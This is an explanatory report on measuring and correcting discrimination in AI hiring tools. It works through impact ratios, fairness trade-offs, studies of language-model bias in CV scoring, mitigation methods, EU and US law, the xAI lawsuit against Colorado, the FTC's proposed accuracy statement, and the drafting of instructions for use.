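The simplest comparison uses two figures. The **selection rate** is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, which here is a place above the interview line. The **impact ratio** is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The table shows an invented batch of 1,400 applications from two groups, and some of its rows are used only later.

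| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 400 |
| Selected | 300 | 84 |
| **Selection rate** | **30%** | **21%** |
| Qualified applicants | 400 (40%) | 88 (22%) |
| Qualified and selected | 240 | 53 |
| Unqualified and selected | 60 | 31 |
| **Share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects** | **40%** | **40%** |
| **Share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects** | **10%** | **10%** |
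| **Precision** (share of selected applicants who are qualified) | **80%** | **63%** |

The impact ratio is 21 / 30, or 0.70. Under a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below four fifths (0.80) generally counts as evidence of an adverse effect. Such a ratio is a reason to investigate, but the employer may still have a good justification. EU law sets no such threshold.

A low ratio can also arise by chance. If the tool selects 30 of 100 people in group A and 8 of 40 in group B, the rates are 30% and 20% and the ratio is 0.67, lower than before. But if the tool treated the groups alike, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in four. With the 1,400 applicants in the table, such a gap would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

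The ratio itself is only an estimate. For the small batch, the plausible range at 95% confidence runs from about 0.34 to 1.33, so the tool might even select group B more often than group A. For the large batch, it runs from about 0.57 to 0.87, so the firm can be confident that the tool selects group B less often, but not that the true ratio is below 0.80.

Discrimination against small minorities is the hardest to detect. If a group makes up 2% of the employer's 10,000 applicants and the employer invites 2% of all applicants to interview, an even-handed tool would select about four people from that group in a year. It would select two or fewer by chance in nearly one year out of four. The employer could combine several years of data, though the tool will probably have changed in the meantime.

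Very large samples have the opposite problem. If a recruitment platform selects 30% of 50,000 men and 29% of 50,000 women, the ratio is 0.97, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, yet chance alone would very rarely produce the gap. The firm needs both the four-fifths rule, which shows roughly whether a gap is large, and a statistical test, which shows whether it is likely to be real.

The firm also has to decide what "selected" means, because its tool produces a ranking and the employer decides how far down to read. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply. The top 2,000 places go to 1,100 men and 900 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.82 times the men's. The top 200 go to 120 men and 80 women, and the ratio falls to 0.67. The ranking passes the four-fifths rule if the employer selects the top 2,000 but fails if it selects only the top 200. The firm should test at the cutoffs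 its customers are likely to use, including the short lists that busy recruiters prefer.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Selection rates don't show whether the people selected can do the job. The lower half of the table adds this information, and the tool looks fair on two measures because its **error rates** are equal across groups. It rejects 40% of the qualified people in each group and selects 10% of the unqualified people in each.

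The selection rates still differ, because a larger share of group A is qualified. **Precision**, the share of selected applicants who are qualified, also differs, at 80% for group A and only 63% for group B. Recruiters who notice this may start to distrust the tool's recommendations for group B, even though its error rates are the same for both groups.

Better engineering would not remove this conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people whom the tool selects, and *f* the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Then

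selection rate = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*)

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the selection rates are equal only when *t* equals *f*. Such a tool is useless because it is as likely to pick an unqualified person as a qualified one. Precision also differs between the groups, unless the tool never selects an unqualified person or never selects a qualified one.

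Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that when groups differ in the share of people who are qualified, an imperfect tool cannot have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across those groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a closely related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

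Both papers followed a public dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The program's developer replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. The two sides were using different measures, and the program could hardly have satisfied both because the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differed.

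A perfect tool avoids the conflict between error rates and precision, but it makes the selection rates in the example less equal. It would select exactly the 40% of group A and the 22% of group B who are qualified, giving an impact ratio of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for the flawed tool. An employer that looked only at the impact ratio would conclude that the perfect tool discriminated more.

The law on unequal effect suggests a sensible order for using the measures, though no formula can settle which one is right. The firm can start with selection rates, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of who is qualified. If it finds a gap, it can ask whether the gap reflects something the job really requires. At that stage, the most important figure is the share of qualified people in each group whom the tool rejects, because they lose an interview they deserved. Precision matters more to the employer,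 which pays for the wasted interviews.

### Who decides who is qualified

This approach depends on the label "qualified", which critics of error-rate measures say may itself be biased. If a recruiter who underrated group B decided that 40% of group A and 22% of group B were qualified, the tool may have learned the same prejudice, and a test against the recruiter's decisions will not detect it.

Suppose that 40% of group B is in fact qualified, just as in group A. That makes 160 people, of whom the recruiters recognised only 88. They labelled the other 72 unqualified, and the tool selects about 10% of them, or 7 people. In total, it selects 60 of the 160 qualified people in group B, or 37.5%, compared with 60% in group A. The firm's report would still show equal error rates.

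This objection is very strong for hiring, where no neutral record shows who could have done a job. The firm's test in the previous section counted applicants as qualified if two experienced recruiters would both invite them. Two recruiters correct each other's mistakes, but they may share assumptions about career gaps. Removing names and dates from the CVs before the recruiters judge them would help. Later job performance is also an imperfect measure, because the employer has it only for the people it hired and managers' ratings can be biased.

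Error rates are useful even when the labels are biased. A large difference between groups is still a warning, and the firm can check how much its conclusion depends on the labels by changing some of them, as in the calculation above. If a modest change would turn equal error rates into a large gap, the firm should not advertise its tool as fair.

### What experiments on language models have found

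Researchers have adapted the name-changing test to language models, which can score hundreds of thousands of CVs cheaply. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned the applicants' identities, so differences in experience, education and skills could not explain a systematic gap between groups.

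The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, these differences could change the probability of being hired by about one to three percentage points. If 2,000 people from one group applied, a gap of two points would mean 40 fewer of them were hired. The firm should test combinations of traits, because a test that compared only men with women, or only Black applicants with white ones, could easily have missed that Black men received lower scores.

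In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions to avoid bias seemed to work in simple hiring tests. When they made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

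Both studies found that the models tended to favour women, but their results for Black men were opposite. They used different models, prompts and CVs, and both sets of models are now old. Neither result is much help in predicting how a tool built on a model from late 2026 will behave. Together, the studies show that a firm cannot assume which group its tool will disadvantage, and that finding no bias with a short, artificial prompt is weak evidence that the tool is unbiased. The hiring firm should test with the full instructions and job descriptions that its customers will use.

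Some bias is unrelated to any protected trait. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied hiring in which applicants use a language model to write their CVs and an employer uses one to judge them. In simulations covering 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs.

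Equality law may not help applicants who wrote their own applications, unless they belong disproportionately to a protected group. It might help older applicants, for example, if they use chatbots less. The Russian draft would have covered this case directly because it refers to behaviour, and this is the best argument for its broad wording. Employers have a reason to care whether or not the law applies, because a tool that rewards the right choice of chatbot is failing to find the best applicants.

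### The sensitive data that a test requires

The firm can invent names for a name-changing test, but it cannot calculate a selection rate for an ethnic group without knowing which applicants belong to it. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a developer can check for bias against women or older people under the ordinary rules for personal data.

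Guessing ethnicity from surnames and postcodes introduces errors and may not avoid the special rules on sensitive data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that those rules can also cover information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait.

The EU's original AI Act let only developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. In 2026, Regulation 2026/1744 added Article 4a, which extends this permission to companies that deploy high-risk systems and to developers and deploying companies of other AI systems and models. According to the regulation's preamble, the reason is that bias can also arise from how a company uses a system, and in systems outside the high-risk list. The permission is already available so that developers can prepare for the high-risk duties.

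A company may use the data only where this is strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security protect the data, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
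4. No other party receives or gains access to the data.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary.

The European Commission had proposed a looser test than strict necessity for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. The National Law Review reported that the EU's two data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that strict necessity remain, and Cooley notes that Parliament and the member states restored it. Their caution is understandable, since a list of job applicants' religions or illnesses could do great harm if it leaked or a recruiter saw it. But allowing the data under tight controls is better than forbidding it, because a company without it may never find out that its tool rejects one ethnic group far more often than another.

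Under these conditions, the firm should start testing with invented names, because synthetic data are enough to look for unequal treatment. It has a good argument that it needs data on real applicants to find out whether career gaps or foreign qualifications put an ethnic minority at a disadvantage. But the fourth condition, read literally, stops the employer from passing its applicants' ethnic data to the firm, which has the expertise to analyse them. The firm could instead send the employer a small program that calculates the selection rates, and receive only the totals. Totals for a very small group, such as one with three members, still need care because they could reveal information about individuals.

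Applicants may also decline to answer. If a third of them leave the question blank and the tool rejects those people unusually often, the remaining answers will make the tool look fairer than it is. The employer can at least compare the selection rates of people who answered and people who did not. It will get more answers if it explains why it is asking and keeps the form away from recruiters.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) stresses that the permission creates no duty to look for bias, though the tool's provider will have one under Article 10 once the high-risk rules apply. Article 4a therefore does not require the employer to calculate an impact ratio, even if it uses the tool on 10,000 people a year. The employer remains liable under equality law if the tool discriminates. This gives a careful employer a reason to measure, but others may avoid measuring because a rejected applicant's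 lawyer could ask to see the figures.

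## Removing a discriminatory function

The remedy for an unfair gap depends on its cause. If the cause is a feature that somebody built, such as a module that infers personality from video, the developer can switch it off and prove that it is off. More often, the model learned the pattern from data, and the developer can only weaken it and measure what remains. The Russian draft of March 2026 required developers to "exclude" discriminatory features, which is possible for a video module but hardly so for a learned pattern. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems from December 2027, is more realistic because it requires developers to detect, prevent and mitigate bias.

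### Switching off a built feature

HireVue, an American company that assesses recorded job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. It said its analysis of their words had improved so much that facial analysis added little.

If the hiring firm had built such a module, it could delete the code, stop collecting the video and remove the module's score from the ranking formula. To show that the removal worked, it could run 500 applications through the tool twice, with a different video attached each time. Every score should stay the same, and any difference would show that some part of the tool still uses the video.

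The old feature can still affect the model through its training data, however. If the firm trained its ranking model on past decisions that relied on the personality scores, the model may have learned to imitate those scores from the text of a CV. The firm then also has to correct what the model learned.

### Deleting the protected trait

The obvious correction, removing names, sex and ethnic origin from the applications, stops the tool from using the trait directly, but other inputs, called proxies, often reveal it. In the best-known example, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's experimental recruiting tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers made the tool neutral to those terms but could not be sure that it would not use other proxies, and Amazon abandoned the project.

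A few weak proxies can together strongly indicate an applicant's sex. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and a CV contains three independent clues, each twice as common among women. The odds that the applicant is a woman are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Deleting one clue still leaves odds of 4 to 1.

In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga and colleagues tested a program that guessed people's occupations from online biographies. After they removed first names and pronouns from the biographies, the program still recognised some occupations more reliably for one sex than for the other.

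Removing information such as names can make discrimination worse. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) describes a French experiment with human recruiters, in which participating firms became less likely to interview minority candidates when names were hidden. One explanation is that recruiters who knew a candidate's background had been more forgiving of weak points in the CV. The firms had volunteered, so they were probably fairer than average, and the result may not hold for others. Removing names is still sensible for the hiring tool, which can assess a payroll clerk without them, but the firm has to test this change like any other.

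### Changing the data or the training

A developer can also rebalance the training data. One standard method, called reweighing, gives each training example a weight:

weight = number expected if group and outcome were unrelated / actual number

Suppose the firm's training data have the same make-up as the 1,400 invented applications in the previous section. In those applications, 400 of the 1,000 people in group A and 88 of the 400 in group B count as qualified. If group and outcome were unrelated, group B would have about 139 qualified people (400 × 488 / 1,400). Each of the 88 therefore gets a weight of about 1.58, and each unqualified person in group B gets about 0.84. After weighting, both groups have the same share of qualified people, 35%.

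This is a reasonable repair if past recruiters underrated group B, but if their judgements were right, it teaches the model something false. It also may not work. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), Wang and colleagues balanced image collections so that each label appeared equally often with men and women, but the models they trained still linked labels with gender about as strongly as before.

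With a fairness constraint, the developer changes the goal of training. The program normally looks for the weights that minimise prediction errors. The developer can have it minimise this sum instead:

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups

Setting λ to 0 gives the original model, and raising it narrows the gap but increases errors. Training requires data on each person's group, but the finished tool can score applicants without it.

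That advantage is partly an illusion, as Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova showed in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018). In their synthetic hiring data, women tended to have longer hair. A model trained to select more women without using sex as an input favoured applicants with long hair. This helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women, although hair length was irrelevant to the job.

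The simplest correction is to set a separate cut-off for each group after training. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Cruz and Hardt evaluated thousands of models on several datasets and found that no other method they tested offered a better combination of accuracy and equal error rates. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) adjusted cut-offs in several public programmes and described the loss of accuracy as negligible. However, United States law prohibits separate cut-offs by race or sex in hiring.

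### Choosing among equally accurate models

Two models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different people. The firm can therefore train, say, 50 versions with different settings and inputs, keep those within half a percentage point of the best accuracy, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups.

This is probably the best general method for a hiring tool. It is designed to lose little accuracy, and it applies the same model and cut-off to every applicant. It also has a basis in American law, under which a worker can win a case over unequal effects by showing that the employer refused an alternative that met its needs with less disparity.

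However, the firm must not rely on the winning version's score, because the best of 50 versions will have been partly lucky on the applications used to compare them. Its gap will usually be larger on new ones. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025) that definitions of a less discriminatory model run into fundamental problems without fresh data. The search may also find nothing useful if every version learned the same prejudice from the same past decisions.

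### Instructions and edits inside a language model

Developers can also give a language model an instruction, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Writing one takes a minute and requires no access to the model's weights, but such instructions failed to prevent discrimination in Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring tests.

The same researchers then edited the models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. They compared these numbers for texts that differed in race or gender and found the direction in which the numbers shifted. They set every applicant's numbers to the same neutral point along that direction, so the model could no longer use that signal to tell the groups apart.

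Nguyen and Tan tried a similar edit on smaller models in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), with less success.

| Experiment | Gap before | After instructions | After an internal edit | Did the edit hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks, hiring | Interview rates differed by up to 12% | Gaps remained in realistic settings | Usually below 1%, always below 2.5% | Yes, in all the settings tested, with performance largely unchanged |
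| Nguyen and Tan, Gemma 2B, university admissions | 26% more white than Black applicants admitted | Every instruction failed | Bias 37% to 57% lower | Only partly; a new prompt format could change how the model represented race |

Edits look more promising than instructions. The hiring firm can make them because it holds the weights of its open model, whereas a company that uses a model through an API usually cannot. But both experiments measured only unequal treatment, so neither shows that an edit would remove the penalty for career gaps, which a model can apply without representing the applicant's sex. The firm would also have to repeat the test on its own model.

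### From 84 people to 96

In the invented batch, the tool has an impact ratio of 0.70. If it still selects 300 people from group A, it has to select 96 people from group B (24%) instead of 84 to reach 0.80. There are several ways to reach that ratio.

| Change | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Position under US employment law, if the groups differ by race or sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
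| None | 300 | 84 | 0.70 | Employer may have to justify the gap |
| Lower cut-off for group B only | 300 | 96 | 0.80 | Forbidden |
| Separate cut-offs, with interviews kept at 384 | 290 | 94 | 0.81 | Forbidden |
| Lower cut-off for everyone | about 560 | about 180 | 0.80 | Generally allowed |
| No penalty for career gaps | 305 | 99 | 0.81 | Generally allowed |

Lowering the cut-off for group B adds the 12 people just below it to those selected for interview. If four of them are qualified, the tool rejects 35% of qualified people in group B instead of 40%, but the share of those selected from the group who are qualified falls from 63% to 59%. Lowering the cut-off for everyone treats all applicants alike but nearly doubles the number of interviews, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

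The last row assumes that the career-gap penalty had kept 15 people from group B and five from group A below the cutoff. If most of them are qualified, dropping the penalty narrows the gap and makes the tool more accurate. The firm should try this first. It may not be enough, because a gap can also reflect a real difference in qualifications. In that case, lawful corrections might not reach 0.80 without unacceptable trade-offs, and the employer would have to justify the remaining gap.

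The ban on separate cut-offs dates from 1991. During the 1980s, the US Employment Service reported job applicants' scores on an aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group, so Black and white applicants who gave the same answers could receive different scores. Congress ended this by adding a rule to Title VII that forbids employers to adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results of employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

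The third row of the table shows the reason for the rule. Ten people in group A lose interviews they would have had if they belonged to group B, which is plainly unequal treatment. Supporters of separate cut-offs answer that a biased score understates what group B can do, so a single cut-off preserves the bias. That is a good reason to repair the score, but under the American rule it does not justify a second cut-off.

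Employers have more legal freedom to change a test before anyone takes it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had passed. But the court said that an employer may consider in advance how to design a test that gives everyone a fair chance. Removing career gaps from a model's inputs or choosing among equally accurate models before release seems to fit that description. The legality of reweighing and fairness constraints is less certain, because they use each person's group to build the model, and the courts have not settled whether that is acceptable.

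EU law is somewhat more flexible. The Court of Justice has allowed employers to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, as long as they consider each candidate individually. It has rejected automatic preference, so a separate cut-off in software would probably fail under EU law too.

### Checking that the correction worked

The firm should test the corrected tool on fresh applications and run the old version on the same ones, so that differences between applicants do not obscure the effect of the correction. If the new batch again contains 1,400 people and the measured ratio is 0.80, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98. If the measured ratio were 0.90, the firm would still need about 1,000 people from group B and 2,500 from group A to rule out a true ratio below 0.80.

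To look for remaining proxies, the firm can train a small separate program to predict applicants' sex or ethnic origin from the information the tool uses. If the program does no better than chance, the test has found no usable proxy. If it does better, the firm has to find out whether the information it relied on affects the tool's ranking.

Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) applied this kind of check to word representations that other researchers had treated for gender bias. Before one of the treatments, a program could tell stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones 98% of the time. Afterwards it was still right 89% of the time, although the standard measure of bias had improved greatly. Asking a model for its reasons does not replace this kind of check. Karvonen and Marks found that models inferred race from details such as a college's name, and that their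 written reasoning showed no sign of the resulting bias.

Combined groups, such as Black women, need their own check. Suppose a tool selects 30% of white women, 20% of white men, 20% of Black women and 30% of Black men, and the four groups are equally large. Women and men then both have a selection rate of 25%, as do Black and white applicants, so each comparison gives a ratio of 1.00. But the ratio between Black women and Black men is 0.67. Groups shrink quickly as more characteristics are combined. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 400 applicants would leave an average of ten in each. The firm can start with the combinations where it has reason to expect disparities, and add data from later batches.

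The firm has to repeat these checks, like the accuracy tests, when it retrains the model, replaces the underlying open model or changes the instructions, because a new version can relearn the discriminatory pattern.

### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

Some American officials and companies object to requiring developers to narrow such gaps at all. The dispute began over Colorado's 2024 law, since repealed, which required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued the state's attorney general on 9 April 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) notes that HR staff can use Grok to screen CVs, which brought the chatbot under the law and exposed the company to penalties of $20,000 per violation.

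The complaint makes four main arguments:

- The law violates free speech by forcing xAI to change Grok's answers to suit the state's views, especially on racial justice.
- It regulates work done entirely outside Colorado whenever a system affects a single Colorado resident.
- Its key terms, including "algorithmic discrimination", are too vague.
- It denies equal protection, because it forbids some unequal treatment but exempts efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

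The federal government joined the case on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the law required companies to prevent unequal effects they did not intend. In its own complaint, it argued that companies would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*).

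Colorado has not answered these arguments in court because the judge suspended the deadlines, but the law's text partly answers them. The exemption covered only expanding a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity. It would have let an employer advertise at more colleges, but not select people by race. The definition of algorithmic discrimination also referred to "unlawful" treatment or impact, which ties it to older discrimination law. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) makes a broader defence, arguing that the law on unequal effects is uniquely relevant to AI because bias enters through training data and design.

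xAI's speech argument is stronger for a chatbot's answers about history than for a score that decides who gets an interview. States have long regulated discriminatory hiring, even though employers reject people in words. The Justice Department has identified a real danger, since a nervous company may well reach for the separate cut-offs that Title VII forbids. But a duty of reasonable care does not require them, and a company can usually begin with lawful corrections such as dropping an irrelevant criterion.

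No court has ruled on any of this. On 27 April, a judge approved an agreement that bars the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 law, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations by xAI or anyone else up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block it. The company must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, a deadline that Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) also reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the deadline as 11 June, which does not match the order. The docket listed no request by 16 November.

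The Colorado Attorney General's office must adopt the rules before the replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. If it meets that deadline, xAI's request is due by late January. The replacement law dropped the duty of care, so xAI would have to rewrite much of its case. But developers can still share liability under the state's older discrimination laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the replacement law divides that liability between developers and deploying companies according to fault.

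Businesses are preparing without knowing when enforcement will start. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise does not bind later decisions and asks for at least 12 months to comply.

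### The FTC's proposed statement

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. It was carrying out an order that President Trump had signed the previous December. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that companies could break the law by training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses.

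Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the most accurate answer to the user's request. A company that secretly steers the output towards another goal therefore deceives its customers, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. Honest mistakes caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception. Obeying a state law is no defence, and federal law overrides a state law that requires such deception.

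The FTC's main example is Colorado's law, including the revised version, because developers there might be liable when customers' use of their products leads to discriminatory outcomes. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* describes the concern that a company might suppress a correct result in favour of one that avoids an unequal outcome. A company can protect itself by disclosing its aims, but the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says the company must make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested" or would expect. Disclosing this only in an inconspicuous line of the terms of service may not be enough.

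Opponents of the FTC's proposed policy statement dispute both its premise and the agency's powers. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in its comment (EFF 2026) that the statement would violate free speech by making the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the agency cannot override state laws when Congress has not done so. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations signed, also asks the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

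Whether removing a discriminatory function makes a system less accurate depends on the correction. Lowering group B's cut-off in the example admits more unqualified people, so a firm that did this secretly while advertising "the best candidates" would mislead employers. Dropping a career-gap penalty that predicts nothing makes the ranking more accurate, so the FTC's theory hardly applies. The theory is weakest where the "correct" answer is itself a biased recruiter's opinion, as it often is in hiring.

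The statement is still a proposal, and comments closed on 31 July. A final version would show companies how the FTC reads the law but would not bind the courts. The agency has meanwhile moved further in the same direction. In August, according to Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, it announced that it would no longer bring cases based on unequal effects.

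Arnold & Porter warn that a company which fine-tunes somebody else's model could face enforcement even for features it cannot control. The hiring firm is such a company, so its safest course is to tell employers prominently what it changed and why. For instance, it could say that the tool ignores career gaps because they did not predict performance in the firm's tests. This explanation must be true, so the hiring firm needs test results that support it.

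## Writing the guide for safe operation

A recruiter who opens the hiring tool for the first time has not read the risk model or the test results, so she mostly has to rely on the guide for safe operation. The guide, which the EU's AI Act calls "instructions for use", describes permitted uses, known limits and the supervision the tool needs. The firm uses the same tests to write several other documents, each for a different reader.

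### One system, several readers

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) suggest starting with the people who will read a disclosure and the decisions it could inform. Sorting the documents this way shows that they serve different purposes.

| Document | Main reader | What the reader has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Regulators | Whether the system meets the legal requirements |
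| Information for downstream developers | Firms that build on somebody else's model | Whether the model suits their product |
| Guide for safe operation | The deploying company | Whether to use the system for a task, and how to supervise it |
| Model cards, system cards and other public reports | Customers, researchers and the public | Whether to trust the developer's claims |

The technical documentation is the most detailed document. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists its main contents as the system's intended purpose, design, data sources, testing methods and risk management. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the developer must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale, but must keep the system's automatic logs for only six months unless another law or the system's purpose requires longer. The EU AI Act does not require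 the developer to show the technical documentation to the employer.

Firms that build on a general-purpose model receive much less information about it than regulators do. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this problem with staff of an Italian bank. Regulators can see how the developer trained the model and why it made its main design choices. A firm that builds on the model is entitled only to a high-level subset of that information, although it must prove that its own product complies. The Act expects the developer and the firm to fill the gap with a written agreement. Its AI Office is supposed to recommend standard terms for it but, Punzi and colleagues report, has not yet published any.

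The hiring firm may be entitled to even less, because the Act exempts genuinely open models from the duty to supply this information unless they pose systemic risk. The firm then depends largely on the model card, a short public description of the model. An employer cannot learn from a model card how the finished tool behaves, since that also depends on the firm's fine-tuning, its instructions to the model and its cut-off for interviews. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues on these grounds for system cards, which describe the whole product. Developers of the most capable models publish system cards alongside the frameworks that laws such as California's SB 53 require.

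### What the EU requires in the guide

Article 13 of the Act will apply to the hiring tool from December 2027. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the guide must contain at least:

- the developer's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose;
- its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the circumstances that could change them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk;
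- its performance for particular groups, "when appropriate";
- the input data it needs and, where applicable, help with interpreting and explaining its output;
- the measures for human supervision;
- any changes that the developer planned at the time of the first conformity assessment;
- the hardware it needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance and updates;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and read its logs.

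The words "when appropriate" allow developers to leave out results for particular groups in some cases. A firm selling a hiring tool could hardly justify leaving them out, because employers need those results to judge whether they are breaking equality law.

The information must be "concise" and "complete", which is hard to achieve in one document. Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements for high-risk hiring systems into a checklist with 488 questions, and a guide that fully answered just the ones about Article 13 would be too long for a busy recruiter. The firm can give recruiters a page on what to do and put the details in a longer reference section for the employer's lawyers and IT staff.

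Article 13 also requires the system itself to be designed transparently enough for the deploying company to interpret its output. If the tool shows only a score of 63 and not what raised or lowered it, a well-written guide will not be enough to explain the score.

### Who writes it in Russia and Colorado

The Russian draft of March 2026 required the operator, which in the hiring case is the employer, to write the guide. The guide had to include a ban on manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, which would be useful for a sales chatbot but has little to do with ranking payroll clerks. BGP Litigation's briefing mentions no duty to state an error rate in the guide. The developer had to document the model's limits, but the briefing mentions no duty to give the operator this documentation. An employer could therefore have had to explain how to use a model safely without ever having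 tested it.

The employer knows things the developer does not, such as how many recruiters it has and how much time each can spend on an application. It would be sensible for the developer to write down what the tests found and for the employer to add who does what. Parliament dropped the operator's guide from the law it passed.

Colorado gives the task to the developer. Its new law, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, applies from 1 January 2027. Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* lists what developers must give deploying companies:

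- a general statement of the intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used in training;
- known limitations, and circumstances in which nobody should use the system;
- instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and meaningful human review;
- the information that deploying companies need for their own notices to the public.

The law covers the hiring tool because it applies to systems that rank or score people in ways that affect job decisions. Developers must also report important updates within a reasonable time and keep their records for at least three years. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that California's new rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, place no similar duty on developers.

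Colorado's list does not mention measured accuracy or results for particular groups. A developer could therefore get away with a vague description of its system's limits more easily in Colorado than in the EU, although a firm that has measured a serious weakness would struggle to argue that it was not a "known limitation".

### A poor entry and a good one

Suppose the hiring firm has dropped its penalty for career gaps, but the tool still misjudges some applicants with foreign qualifications. The firm cannot fully correct this, because no complete list exists of the world's diplomas and what each is worth. A poor guide would deal with the problem in one sentence:

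> The tool may be less accurate for some users.

The sentence is true of almost any software, and a recruiter cannot act on it. It even names the wrong people, since the users are recruiters and the errors affect applicants. A good entry, with invented figures, might read:

> The developer tested the tool on 300 qualified applicants with foreign qualifications who applied for office jobs in 2026. The tool wrongly placed 15 of them (5%) below the interview line, compared with 6 of 600 qualified applicants (1%) with domestic qualifications. The error rate rose to 11% (11 of 100, plausible range 6% to 19%) when the CV named the qualification only in a language other than English. The tool flags these applications. A recruiter must read a flagged application in full, without seeing its score, before rejecting it.

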